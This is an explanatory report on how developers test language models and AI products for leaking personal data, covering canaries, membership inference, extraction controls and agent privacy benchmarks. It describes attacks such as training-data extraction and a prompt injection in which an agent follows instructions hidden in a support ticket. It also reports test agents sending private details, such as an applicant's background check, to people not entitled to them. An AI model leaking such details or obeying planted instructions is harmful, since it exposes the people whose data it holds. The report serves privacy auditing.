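A canary is a random secret that a developer makes up and plants in the training data. The model can't infer it from general knowledge, so if the model reproduces it, the developer can be more confident that the model memorized it rather than guessed it. Carlini and colleagues proposed the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018).

Suppose a developer adds the sentence "The choir's account number is" to its training data, followed by nine random digits. After training, it computes the likelihood of the sentence with every possible nine-digit number and ranks the numbers from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

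exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, log₂(1) is 0 and the exposure is about 29.9, the highest possible value. If it ranks thousandth, the exposure is about 19.9. A model that had learned nothing about the number would rank it at random, typically near the middle, where the exposure is about 1. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses someone working down the list would need.

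Calculating a billion likelihoods for each canary takes a lot of computing time, so *The Secret Sharer* also provides ways to estimate exposure. The simplest is to compare the true number with a random sample of alternatives. If the model assigns the true number a higher likelihood than all of a million sampled alternatives, its exposure is probably about 20 or more, but the sample can't show whether it ranks first among the full billion.

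Exposure values are comparable only between secrets of the same kind, since even a four-digit code that ranks first has an exposure of just 13.3. A high exposure also doesn't mean the model will output the secret, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out in a study of fine-tuning. A nine-digit number could rank first with a likelihood of one in a million if every other number were less likely. The study therefore measures exposure and recovery separately, and uses exposure to detect memorization too weak to appear in generated text.

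### Stronger canaries

A canary that the model has trouble learning will make the model look safer than it is. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier audits underestimated leakage because their canaries were too basic. One canary it proposes repeats a pair of tokens that each occur once in the fine-tuning data but never side by side.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google Research (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. The resulting text is unusual enough to stand out but structured enough for a model to learn. They fine-tuned a Gemma model with 12 billion weights on the Enron emails plus 3,000 canaries, and held back another 3,000 as a control. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens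 of each canary and checked whether it produced the next 10. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the number of held-back canaries the model completed from the number of trained-on canaries it completed.

Moderately random canaries revealed more memorization in this test than any of the alternatives, which included real Enron emails, random tokens and a template filled with an invented name, address and phone number. A developer that planted only the template would have measured less leakage. But the template looks much more like Oldenkamp's contact details, so it may be the better guide to how well the model memorizes ordinary entries of that kind, while the high-temperature canaries are closer to a worst case.

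In the main experiment, the researchers planted ten copies of each canary, replacing 6.4 percent of the training data in total. They say a commercial developer might use fewer to protect the model's quality, though that would make the results less certain. They recommend planting canaries in the final model's training run so that the audit covers the model the company will release.

Some developers release text generated by a fine-tuned model but keep the model private. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, found that canaries designed for testing a model are not the best for testing its generated text. Mitchell and colleagues test such text by training a second model on it and looking for traces of the original canaries in that model.

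### Audits that need one training run

Older audits trained many models, some with a given record and some without it, and compared them. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) sets out a much cheaper procedure:

1. The developer writes a large set of canaries and decides at random, as if by tossing a coin, whether to include each one.
2. It trains one model.
3. It gives each canary a score, such as the likelihood that the model assigns to it.
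4. It guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not. It can leave the rest undecided.
5. It counts the correct guesses.

The number of correct guesses gives a minimum for how much the training process leaks. Auditors usually express this minimum as a value of ε, the measure used in differential privacy. Differential privacy is a way of training that provably limits how much any one record can change the model. In its simplest form, a limit of ε means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A guesser can then expect to be right about a canary's presence at most e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1) of the time, which is 73 percent for ε = 1. If a developer guesses 800 out of 1,000 correctly, ε is almost certainly above 1.

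A low result may only mean that the audit was weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) audited image models trained with a guaranteed limit of ε = 8. Random canaries showed that ε was at least roughly 0.1, and optimized ones raised that minimum to about 0.4, so the true leakage could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 8.

In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) describe a free toolkit from Meta that developers can use for these audits. It includes one-run analysis, extraction and membership inference. Melis and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals assume each canary gives an independent result, which isn't true when a single model trains on all of them. The toolkit includes a separate method for that case.

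### Membership inference

Guessing which canaries a model trained on is a form of membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. Testers can also use membership inference on real documents. They already have the text, so a correct answer reveals only that the text was in the training data. Even that can be sensitive, and CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for testers from France's data protection authority, gives the example of a register of psychiatric patients.

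A model also assigns high probability to routine sentences, so the tester needs to know how likely the text would be under a similar model that hadn't trained on it. Strong tests use reference models, also called shadow models. The tester trains many of them on random halves of a dataset, so about half of the models have trained on any given text. A method called LiRA then checks whether the target model's result on the text looks more like the results of the models that trained on it or of those that didn't.

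Developers who fine-tune a model can use the original model as a reference. Mitchell and colleagues measure how much fine-tuning raised each canary's likelihood. A model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with.

The largest test of LiRA on language models comes from Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each main test. They report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

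Among models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights. The billion-weight model scored 0.553, barely better than guessing. Vulnerability rose steadily with size when the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, but not when they increased the data along with the model, as developers normally do. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC of a 140-million-weight model to 0.797. Many individual predictions could flip if the training data came in a different order.

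Tests that need less computation because they don't use reference models have sometimes reported an AUC of around 0.8, but several of them compared texts from the training data with newer texts from after training. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*. If the training data contains books from before 2020 and the comparison set contains books from after 2023, a program can separate them by vocabulary and topic without using the model. In fair comparisons, these tests often do little better than guessing.

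Correctly inferring that a passage was in the training data does little to show whether the model will output it. The LiRA researchers took the 1,000 passages that their test flagged most confidently for the 140-million-weight model, and 713 of them were in the training data. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. Of the 713, the easiest passage to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. This result may not hold for text that appears hundreds of times in the training data, but it means developers can't substitute membership inference for an extraction test.

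### Cost, access and what outsiders cannot repeat

| Test | Main cost | Access it needs | What an outsider cannot repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverable extraction | Low: one short run of the model per passage | Training text and a way to send unformatted prompts; token probabilities for the version with many attempts | Drawing a random sample of the training data and checking matches against it |
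| Canaries | Little extra computing, but the developer must plan before training and give up some real training text | Control of the training data; token probabilities to compute exposure | Planting secrets in a model that the developer has already trained |
| Membership inference | High for a model trained from scratch, with 128 reference models for each main test in the largest study; low for a fine-tuned model | Training data, details of the training method and token probabilities | Training comparable reference models and finding a fair set of texts from outside the training data |

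The resources needed for reference models are a problem for developers too. CNIL asks companies that apply to test its planned auditing software whether they could supply such models and, if not, whether the main obstacle is computing power, code or software.

Outsiders who know some of a model's training data can use partial substitutes for these tests. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi, 2025) uses random strings that already occur in common training sets, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web addresses. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and check whether the model favors the real ones, so the real strings work as canaries that nobody had to plant. Cebere and colleagues compare known training texts with other texts and correct statistically for differences between the two sets. The correction works only if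 the sets are similar enough to compare. They tried the method on the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

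## How much does a positive or a negative result prove?

A leak test can raise a false alarm by counting an item as memorized when the model guessed it or copied it from the prompt. It can also miss a memorized item that a different prompt, more attempts or a looser rule for matches would have revealed. Developers can estimate false alarms by running the same test on material that the model never trained on. Missed items are harder to measure, but developers can use simple arithmetic to work out how much a test that found no leaks could have missed.

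### Prompts that give away the answer

A model can sometimes work out Marta Oldenkamp's email address from her name and employer. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how many apparent leaks arise this way. They tested three open models from the mGPT family, with 560 million to 13 billion weights, on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the models' public training data.

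They argue that a correct output is evidence of memorization only if the model still produces it when the prompt reveals little of the answer. They call this cue-resistant memorization, and they score each prompt between 0 and 1:

cue score = longest run of characters that the item and the prompt share ÷ length of the item

The score for an email address is the average of the scores for the part before the @ sign and the domain, weighted by length. A prompt with the words "Marta Oldenkamp" contains all 14 letters of marta.oldenkamp. If it reveals nothing of a seven-letter domain, the score is 14/21, or 0.67. The cue-resistant hit rate is the share of items that the model reproduces exactly, counting only prompts that score below a chosen threshold.

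When Luo and colleagues prompted the largest model with the 100 tokens that preceded each item, it completed 527 email addresses (1.08 percent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 percent). The average cue score was 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with a cue score below 0.5, the completion rate was nearly zero in every language. Many of the completed phone numbers came after a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

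When prompted with templates containing a person's name, the same model produced 172 correct email addresses. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the name. The model produced 12 correct phone numbers, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the number's digits. These hits also disappeared at low cue scores.

Two other kinds of test showed little leakage to begin with. Eight membership inference methods scored AUCs between 0.5 and 0.6, close to random guessing. When the researchers simply asked for lists of contact details, about 0.3 percent of the largest model's answers were real.

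The most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 items that the models had not trained on. At any given level of overlap, the models completed these about as often as items from the training data, so most of the hits can occur without memorization.

The results don't fully support the conclusion that leakage is negligible. A hit with a high cue score is ambiguous, because the model may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed. A few hits had low scores, including an English phone number at 0.20 and a Belarusian email address at zero. The 0.3 percent of real answers included 2,074 phone numbers, and Luo and colleagues don't estimate how many of those would match by chance. They also tested older models with one response per prompt, and did not study fine-tuning or attacks that use a model's weights.

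A similar control gave the opposite result in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026), which tested a model with 8 billion weights after fine-tuning on Enron emails. The strongest test recovered 6.33 percent of email addresses from emails the model had trained on and 0.11 percent from emails it had not. For phone numbers, the rates were 4.56 and 0.05 percent, so guessing can explain only a small part of the leakage in either case.

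### Completing text that was not in the training data

A model can also reproduce a long passage exactly even when its training data contained no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and found 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. Retrained models could still complete up to about 40 percent of the deleted sequences.

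The main explanation was near-copies in the training data. The researchers searched the data for a few of these sequences, chosen at random, and found slightly different versions of each. When they instead deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the model could still complete only about 1 percent of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model and found that much of the text that model had memorized was software licenses and other boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions.

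People have sometimes used these results to argue that extraction is poor evidence of memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, because a model that trained on a near-copy of a text has in effect trained on the text. For personal data, their view makes more sense. If the choir newsletter printed Oldenkamp's number with hyphens and the model writes it with spaces, it has still leaked her number.

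A developer that searches its training data for the exact output and finds nothing may dismiss a real leak as a lucky guess. A dishonest developer could exploit this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of a passage with up to half the tokens replaced at random, and the models learned to recite the original.

### The controls an audit needs

The most useful control is a group of people who are absent from the training data but otherwise resemble the people in the test, with similar names, employers and countries. The developer should test both groups in the same way. Any hits in the control group are false alarms.

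Cooper and colleagues ran this comparison on OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and a control group of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training ended. The model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54 percent of the training passages. The estimated false alarm rate was 1.84 percent, so guessing could account for about 24 percent of the apparent extractions. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the only match in the control group was text the model had trained on.

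Most contact details are much shorter than 50 tokens, so they need this control more than long passages do. But the 24 percent figure doesn't apply to them, because ten random digits are far harder to guess than ten tokens of encyclopedia prose, while an email address that follows a firm's pattern may be easier.

If the developer can compute likelihoods, it can use the control group to set a threshold. Suppose it has a control group of 999 people and accepts a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It counts Oldenkamp's number as memorized only if the number's likelihood is above the tenth highest in the control group. The 1 percent applies to each person separately, so a test of 10,000 people whose details the model had not memorized would produce about 100 false alarms.

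A second control is to keep the prompt the same and change the item, as ProPILE does when it uses a random person's details for comparison. This can reveal phone numbers that the model is likely to produce for anyone, such as a common helpline number.

The developer should also repeat the test with prompts that contain no part of the answer. A prompt could refer to Oldenkamp as the mayor of her town and leave out her name and firm. If the model still gives her email address, guessing is a much less likely explanation. If it doesn't, the earlier hit remains ambiguous.

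It can be hard to find people who are absent from trillions of tokens of training data. Cooper and colleagues used a recent novel as a control for an older book in the same series, and had to remove the recent novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly trained on. Leaving training text in a control raises the threshold, so the test misses real leaks.

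### Why a clean result can mislead

A refusal is weak evidence that the model has not memorized the data. Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that this training does not eliminate memorization. A chatbot that refuses to give Oldenkamp's number may still assign the number a high probability after a differently worded prompt. A developer can check by computing the number's probability after the newsletter text, ideally in the version of the model from before it was trained to refuse.

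A test's result also depends on how the model picks its tokens and on the number of attempts, as Hayes and colleagues showed with the Enron emails. By comparison with a newer book by the same author, Cooper and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some memorized passages were so improbable that nobody could extract them by sampling, so proving memorization does not always establish a practical risk.

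Exact matching also misses leaks. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) showed that models can slightly alter memorized text, so a check for identical wording doesn't catch it. A developer should at least remove spaces, punctuation and country codes before comparing phone numbers.

A model that passes a test can also start to leak personal data after further training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned models on text in which each email address appeared once, and tested them at regular intervals with 25,000 prompts. They could not extract some addresses soon after the model trained on them, but could do so after it had trained on other people's details. In some settings, these addresses made up as much as a third of those memorized.

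The trigger was usually text containing the same names. Across 30 checkpoints and five training runs, the researchers found 177 such addresses. When they removed later text that contained names from those addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 of the addresses could no longer be extracted. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't rely on a test run before fine-tuning, even for data the model had already trained on.

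### What zero leaks in n tests can rule out

Suppose a developer tests n randomly chosen passages and finds no leaks. If the true share of passages that leak is p, the chance that all n tests come back clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

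p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n random tests find no leaks, the 95 percent upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n tests would find at least one leak more than 95 percent of the time.

For a test of a million passages, the limit is 3 in a million. A corpus of 13 trillion tokens contains 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so a test of this size that finds no memorization is still compatible with up to 390,000 memorized passages. Google reported no memorization in VaultGemma after a test of about this size, though an outside team has since retested the model.

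The true number could be zero, and many memorized passages would contain no personal data. The limit of 390,000 also covers only passages that the same test would detect, so it excludes any that greedy search misses but repeated sampling reveals.

The calculation holds only for simple random sampling, in which every passage has the same chance of selection. Suppose the developer instead divides its million tests equally among ten sources, and one of them makes up 60 percent of the corpus. That source has 78 billion passages but only 100,000 tests, so its limit is 3 in 100,000, or 2.34 million passages. Prompts that employees write by hand are not a random sample, so 10,000 clean results from them don't give a limit. Similarly, 1,000 attempts to extract one person's data don't count as tests of 1,000 people.

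A developer can get a more useful limit by sampling only passages that contain personal data. If a developer tested a random 100,000 of the estimated 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile and none leaked, the limit for the whole collection would be about 380 addresses.

### How a small rate grows with use

Even a very low leak rate adds up across many users. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in 10 million leaks personal data, there will be about 10 leaks a day. A test of 10,000 random conversations would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, that result would be compatible with as many as 30,000 leaks a day.

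The share of training passages that a model can complete does not measure the leak rate per conversation, because few users paste 50 tokens of an old newsletter into a chatbot. The risk to one person also depends on who is looking for their data. Hardly anyone asks about Oldenkamp, but someone who wants her number may ask many times.

### The dispute over how rare leaks are

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that people overstate the problem and opposes rules that treat a model as a store of personal records. Stout points out that recent large models reproduce only about 1 to 4 percent of the passages in extraction tests, and that most of these are heavily repeated text. People with a large online presence are therefore most at risk, while details about a private individual that appeared once are unlikely to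 come out. Stout adds that many outputs that look like personal data are guesses or inventions, which the results of Luo and colleagues support.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Stout calculates a rate of 0.1 percent from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), which confirmed 604 memorized examples among more than 600,000 GPT-2 outputs. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, and found memorized text in 33.5 percent of the ones they checked. Stout's rate therefore counts every unchecked output as free of memorized text. The 33.5 percent isn't the overall rate either, because the researchers chose the most suspicious outputs to check. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* describes the GPT-2 result as a loose lower bound.

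Stout also lists phone numbers among the predictable strings that models memorize easily, but a phone number has a predictable format and mostly unpredictable digits. If models did memorize phone numbers easily, that would be a reason to worry more about personal data. According to the brief itself, the 1 to 4 percent figure comes mostly from ordinary text and doesn't directly show whether someone can get a model to reveal sensitive details.

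The claim about details that appear only once is probably right for most of a model's original training data, because leakage rose steeply with repetition in the Enron test by Makhlouf and colleagues. The claim is less reliable for fine-tuning, since every address that Borkar and colleagues extracted had appeared once. The GPT-2 study also recovered six people's usernames from a chat log in a single training document, although a name can occur many times within one log.

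The main objection to Stout's argument is that we can learn little from a low average about the people whose data does leak. Sixteen of the 604 examples from GPT-2 contained private individuals' contact details. Google Research's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* describes a short prompt that made the model produce one person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. That person is equally exposed whether the model leaks details about sixteen people or sixteen thousand.

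In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) argue formally that low average leakage can hide the exposure of individuals. They imagine a system that always reveals whether one particular person was in its training data but protects everyone else. Each additional protected person lowers the average leakage, so the developer can make it as low as they like. Likewise, if 10 of 10,000 people in a test are exposed, the rate is 0.1 percent. Adding 990,000 people who are safe lowers it to 0.001 percent, though the same 10 people are still exposed.

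They also tested five privacy defenses on image models. Using stronger attacks and looking at the most vulnerable records, they found about ten times as much leakage as earlier evaluations had. Those tests measured membership inference, so the factor of ten doesn't apply to leaked phone numbers. Their recommendation to test the records most likely to leak, and to report those results separately, still applies. A developer could do this by publishing the number of people whose details exceed a given likelihood of leaking, along with the highest likelihood found. An average is still useful for comparing two models on the same test.

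Finding the most exposed people doesn't make it easy to protect everyone, because removing their data can expose others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues removed the records most vulnerable to an attack and retrained their models, and some previously safe records became vulnerable. Borkar and colleagues found the same effect in language models, where removing some people's email addresses led the model to memorize other people's.

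## Which leaks does a test of the bare model miss?

Extraction tests, canaries and membership inference all look for traces of training data in a model's behavior. But a chatbot product connects the model to other parts, such as web search, notes from earlier conversations, a company's documents, and tools that can read an inbox or send an email. A clean result on a memorization test is no evidence that the product keeps personal data from these sources private.

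*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes three things that people call an AI system's memory: what the model learned in training, the text it can read during a conversation (its context), and the notes that the application saves for later. Chatting with a model almost never changes its weights. If a user tells an assistant about an illness, the application may save a note and put it back into the context weeks later. No test of the weights can find that note, because the application stores it separately. Barberá and Popa-Fabre therefore propose assessing privacy risks at two levels, the model and the system around it.

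Testers of a whole product also have to decide who may receive what. A financial adviser needs to know a client's income to do the job, so the client's assistant may share it even though the adviser did not supply it. To make these decisions, many researchers use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is acceptable when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, Oldenkamp's doctor should know about her illness, but her bank should not.

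### Repeating stored details to the wrong person

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has saved a user's income and his mild hypertension. He asks it to write to a financial adviser about investments. The message should mention his income but not his hypertension, yet the assistant includes both.

The test used ten invented profiles, each with an average of 147 personal details and about 45 tasks, such as writing to a loan officer to apply for a loan. Each model received the full profile as stored memories and wrote every message five times, and another model identified which details appeared. GPT-5 judged whether each detail was inappropriate for a task from the viewpoint of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The test scored only the details on which all three viewpoints agreed.

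A detail counted as leaked if it appeared even once in a message where it didn't belong. GPT-5 leaked 0.1 percent of the details after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. When the researchers ran each task five times, the figure reached 25.1 percent. These figures are cumulative shares of details, not shares of messages. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, because the researchers graded it against its own judgments.

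GPT-4o leaked the least of the eight models (14.8 percent), but it also left out more than half of the details the tasks required. An assistant that revealed nothing would have a perfect privacy score, so a developer needs to report both how much a model leaks and how much required detail it omits. Telling the models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

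Retrieved documents can leak in the same way. If Oldenkamp's accounting firm gives its staff an assistant that searches the firm's files, the assistant could show Oldenkamp's medical certificate to a trainee who asks about sick leave.

### Inferring private facts from harmless text

A model can also infer a private fact that nobody has stored. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes a commuter who complains online about waiting to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this maneuver. The researchers tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit profiles, asking for traits such as age, income and place of birth. In about 85 percent of cases, the best model's first guess matched the answer of researchers who had read the profiles. The figure therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, not with verified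 facts. Anonymization software didn't prevent the inferences, because the models also used clues such as regional slang.

Newer models can sometimes name the writer of an anonymous text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, with no web search or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55 percent of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorized them.

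However, the model could have learned from its training data how those researchers write. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2 percent of texts by authors it rated as completely unfamiliar. The information is therefore partly in the weights, but an extraction test misses it because the model can identify an author without reproducing a training passage. Oldenkamp is probably harder to identify than a researcher who has published dozens of papers.

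A model with web search can also combine facts that are harmless separately. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who posts a conference acceptance email with the name hidden and mentions that it is a first paper. In another post, the student praises the food near campus, and the post shows the city. The city has only one university, so the conference's public list of papers may reveal the student's name. The researchers also built an agent that starts with little more than a person's name and employer or university. It compiled profiles with over 90 percent factual accuracy, each within 10 minutes and for less than $3.

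### Passing data on while doing a task

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps using tools. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with invented people in which a recruiting coordinator asked GPT-6 Astra, acting as an agent, to email an engineering manager about the current job applicants. The agent read the files and included in the email a note that one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanor from 2017. The manager was entitled to a summary of the applicant's progress but not to the background check.

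The benchmark has 936 such tasks in 11 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. The researchers tested 12 agents, each combining a model with a framework (the software that connects the model to its tools). A second model compared what each agent sent or wrote with a list of protected details. A human reviewer agreed with its verdict on 46 of 50 tasks.

In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework to 94.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. The share rose by 4 to 19 percentage points when a task was counted as leaky if any of five runs leaked. The agents completed at least 93 percent of the tasks, so high task completion didn't prevent leaks.

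The clearest evidence that testing the model alone is not enough is that the same model leaked at different rates in different frameworks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 percent of tasks in Claude Code and 43.6 percent in OpenClaw. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9 percent in OpenClaw and 45.0 percent in OpenAI's own framework. A memorization test of either model would give the same result for both frameworks.

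A test that looks only for standard identifiers would also miss most of the problem. On average, the agents leaked 84.7 percent of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect, compared with 17.1 percent of the credit card details and 29.4 percent of the Social Security numbers.

These rates almost certainly overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for instance by asking for the source's exact words, and kept only tasks where another agent had already leaked. The differences between agents are more informative than the absolute rates.

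### Does research concentrate too much on memorization?

Mireshghallah and Li argued in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (October 2025) that researchers pay too much attention to memorization and too little to more pressing risks. They divided privacy incidents into five types and used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 AI privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by the type each addressed.

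| Type of incident | Example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of training data | A model recites a phone number from a web page | 48.4% |
| Direct leakage of chats | A provider leaves its database of conversations open to the public | 43.6% |
| Inference of personal traits | A model works out where someone took a photo | 5.8% |
| Leakage from context, memory or agents | An agent follows instructions hidden in a support ticket and posts private database records there | 2.0% |
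| Aggregation of public facts | A search agent finds the name of someone's cat, a common password recovery question | 0.2% |

Stout and others argue that models rarely recite text from their original training data unless that text was repeated in it. Other kinds of leak have already affected many people. For example, more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok became publicly searchable after users pressed a button to share them.

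The paper counts are weaker evidence than they look. Assistants with memory and tools were uncommon for most of the ten years, so the low share for agents partly reflects when the papers appeared. The training data category also includes work on differential privacy, membership inference and even model theft. In a check of 50 papers, GPT-4.1 sorted 96 percent correctly. The 4 percent error rate is larger than the share of papers in either of the two smallest categories, so those categories are clearly small but their exact shares are uncertain.

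A count of papers also can't show which type of incident does the most harm, and Mireshghallah and Li don't measure how often each type occurs. Their argument relies mainly on the incidents themselves. It gives good reason to test for other leaks as well as memorization, but not to test less for memorization.

One obstacle is that researchers can't ethically publish real private prompts. As a partial substitute, *PANOPTICON* (Thornton, Pritom and Gupta, 2026) provides 67,718 computer-generated prompts, most of which contain invented personal details.

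### Why developers still need to test the bare model

The main reason to keep testing the bare model is that memorized data is much harder to remove than data an application stores or can open. Loomba and Leong explain that an application usually keeps its saved notes in storage the company can search, so the company can correct or delete an entry, though it must also find any summaries that repeat it. If an agent reads too many files, the company can restrict its access the same day. But deleting the choir newsletter from the web wouldn't remove Oldenkamp's number from a model that had already memorized it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the product's filters.

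People whose details are in the training data may also never have used the product. Oldenkamp can't protect her number by changing a privacy setting or deleting a chat. The same is true of the job applicant in the agent example, but the recruiter's company at least knows it holds his file and can control who reads it.

Mireshghallah and Li themselves accept that memorization during fine-tuning is a serious risk. They cite research in which fine-tuning raised memorization rates from 0–5 percent to 60–75 percent. Their reassurance about original training data applies mainly to text that appeared fewer than four times, so it may not cover Oldenkamp's number, which dozens of websites copied.

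### When a test goes out of date

A test result applies to one version of a product. Developers often change the model, the instructions, the filters or the permissions, and any of these changes can create a new leak.

Even harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at judging what is appropriate to share. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models, the newest of them GPT-4.1, on 3,000 office tasks in which an assistant used emails and files without asking first. They then tested the models' judgment about sharing in 493 unrelated scenarios. Accuracy fell by an average of 70.2 percent relative to the original models. When the assistant in the training examples asked for permission, accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percent.

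In another experiment, two models' accuracy on the privacy scenarios fell by 17 to 19 percent after fine-tuning on real customer support conversations, while their scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2 percent. A developer that repeated only the safety test would have missed the decline.

Changing a model's instructions can greatly change how much it leaks, even if the model itself stays the same. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that uses a model's answers to harmless requests to infer a secret number in its context. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the attack recovered about 5 percent of the digits when the model had a one-line confidentiality instruction and 64 percent when it had a long policy. Random guessing would recover 10 percent. A developer could therefore make a leak worse by writing more detailed privacy instructions.

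Permissions can change without any change to the model. According to Mireshghallah and Li, an update in July 2025 automatically gave Google's Gemini access to users' phone, messages and WhatsApp data. Earlier tests of Gemini without that access could not show how it would handle those messages.

The tests that a developer should repeat depend on what it changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
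| New or fine-tuned model | Memorization, with prompts retuned for the new weights, and then memory, documents and agent tasks in the full product |
| New instructions or filters | The full product, including requests worded to get around the filter |
| New data source, tool or permission | Whether data from the new source reaches people who shouldn't have it |
| New agent framework | All agent tasks, even if the model is the same |

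A developer can adapt the canary method to test a new data source. It could put an invented employee's medical certificate in the personnel folder, sign in as a trainee without access to that folder, and ask several ordinary questions about sick leave. It could then have an agent write to someone outside the company, and check whether the message contains any of the invented details.

The retest must also be large enough to detect a change. With 936 tasks, Guo and colleagues could measure a leak rate of 32.5 percent to within about 3 percentage points. With 100 tasks, the margin would be about 9 points, so a developer could easily miss a rise from 32 to 40 percent. Using the same tasks before and after the change makes the comparison more precise. The number of runs per task also has to stay the same.

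## What have developers published about their own tests?

A test result applies to one version of a product, so anyone who wants a model's results has to look in the documents released with it. The developer usually publishes a technical report, which explains how it built the model, or a shorter system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's tests and risks. Google has described its memorization tests in more detail than most developers, but its July 2026 report on the Gemma 4 models has no memorization results.

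### Refusal tests and memorization tests

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier generation of Google's open models, describes two very different privacy tests. In one, Google tested for memorization by using discoverable extraction on passages from the models' training data.

The other is a refusal test, which measures whether a chatbot declines requests it should decline. Google sent the models many made-up hostile requests, and human raters judged whether each answer broke the company's policies. One policy forbids revealing personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers. Google describes the overall violation rate as low but gives no figure and no separate result for personal data, so the models could have done worse on that policy than on the others.

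A model that declines to give Marta Oldenkamp's mobile number passes this refusal test even if it has memorized the number, and one that invents a number might fail. The test is a reasonable way to check how a chatbot responds when someone asks outright for an address, but a poor way to measure memorization. It's also less relevant to an open model like Gemma, because Google also publishes the base versions, which haven't been trained to refuse requests.

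### Google's memorization results

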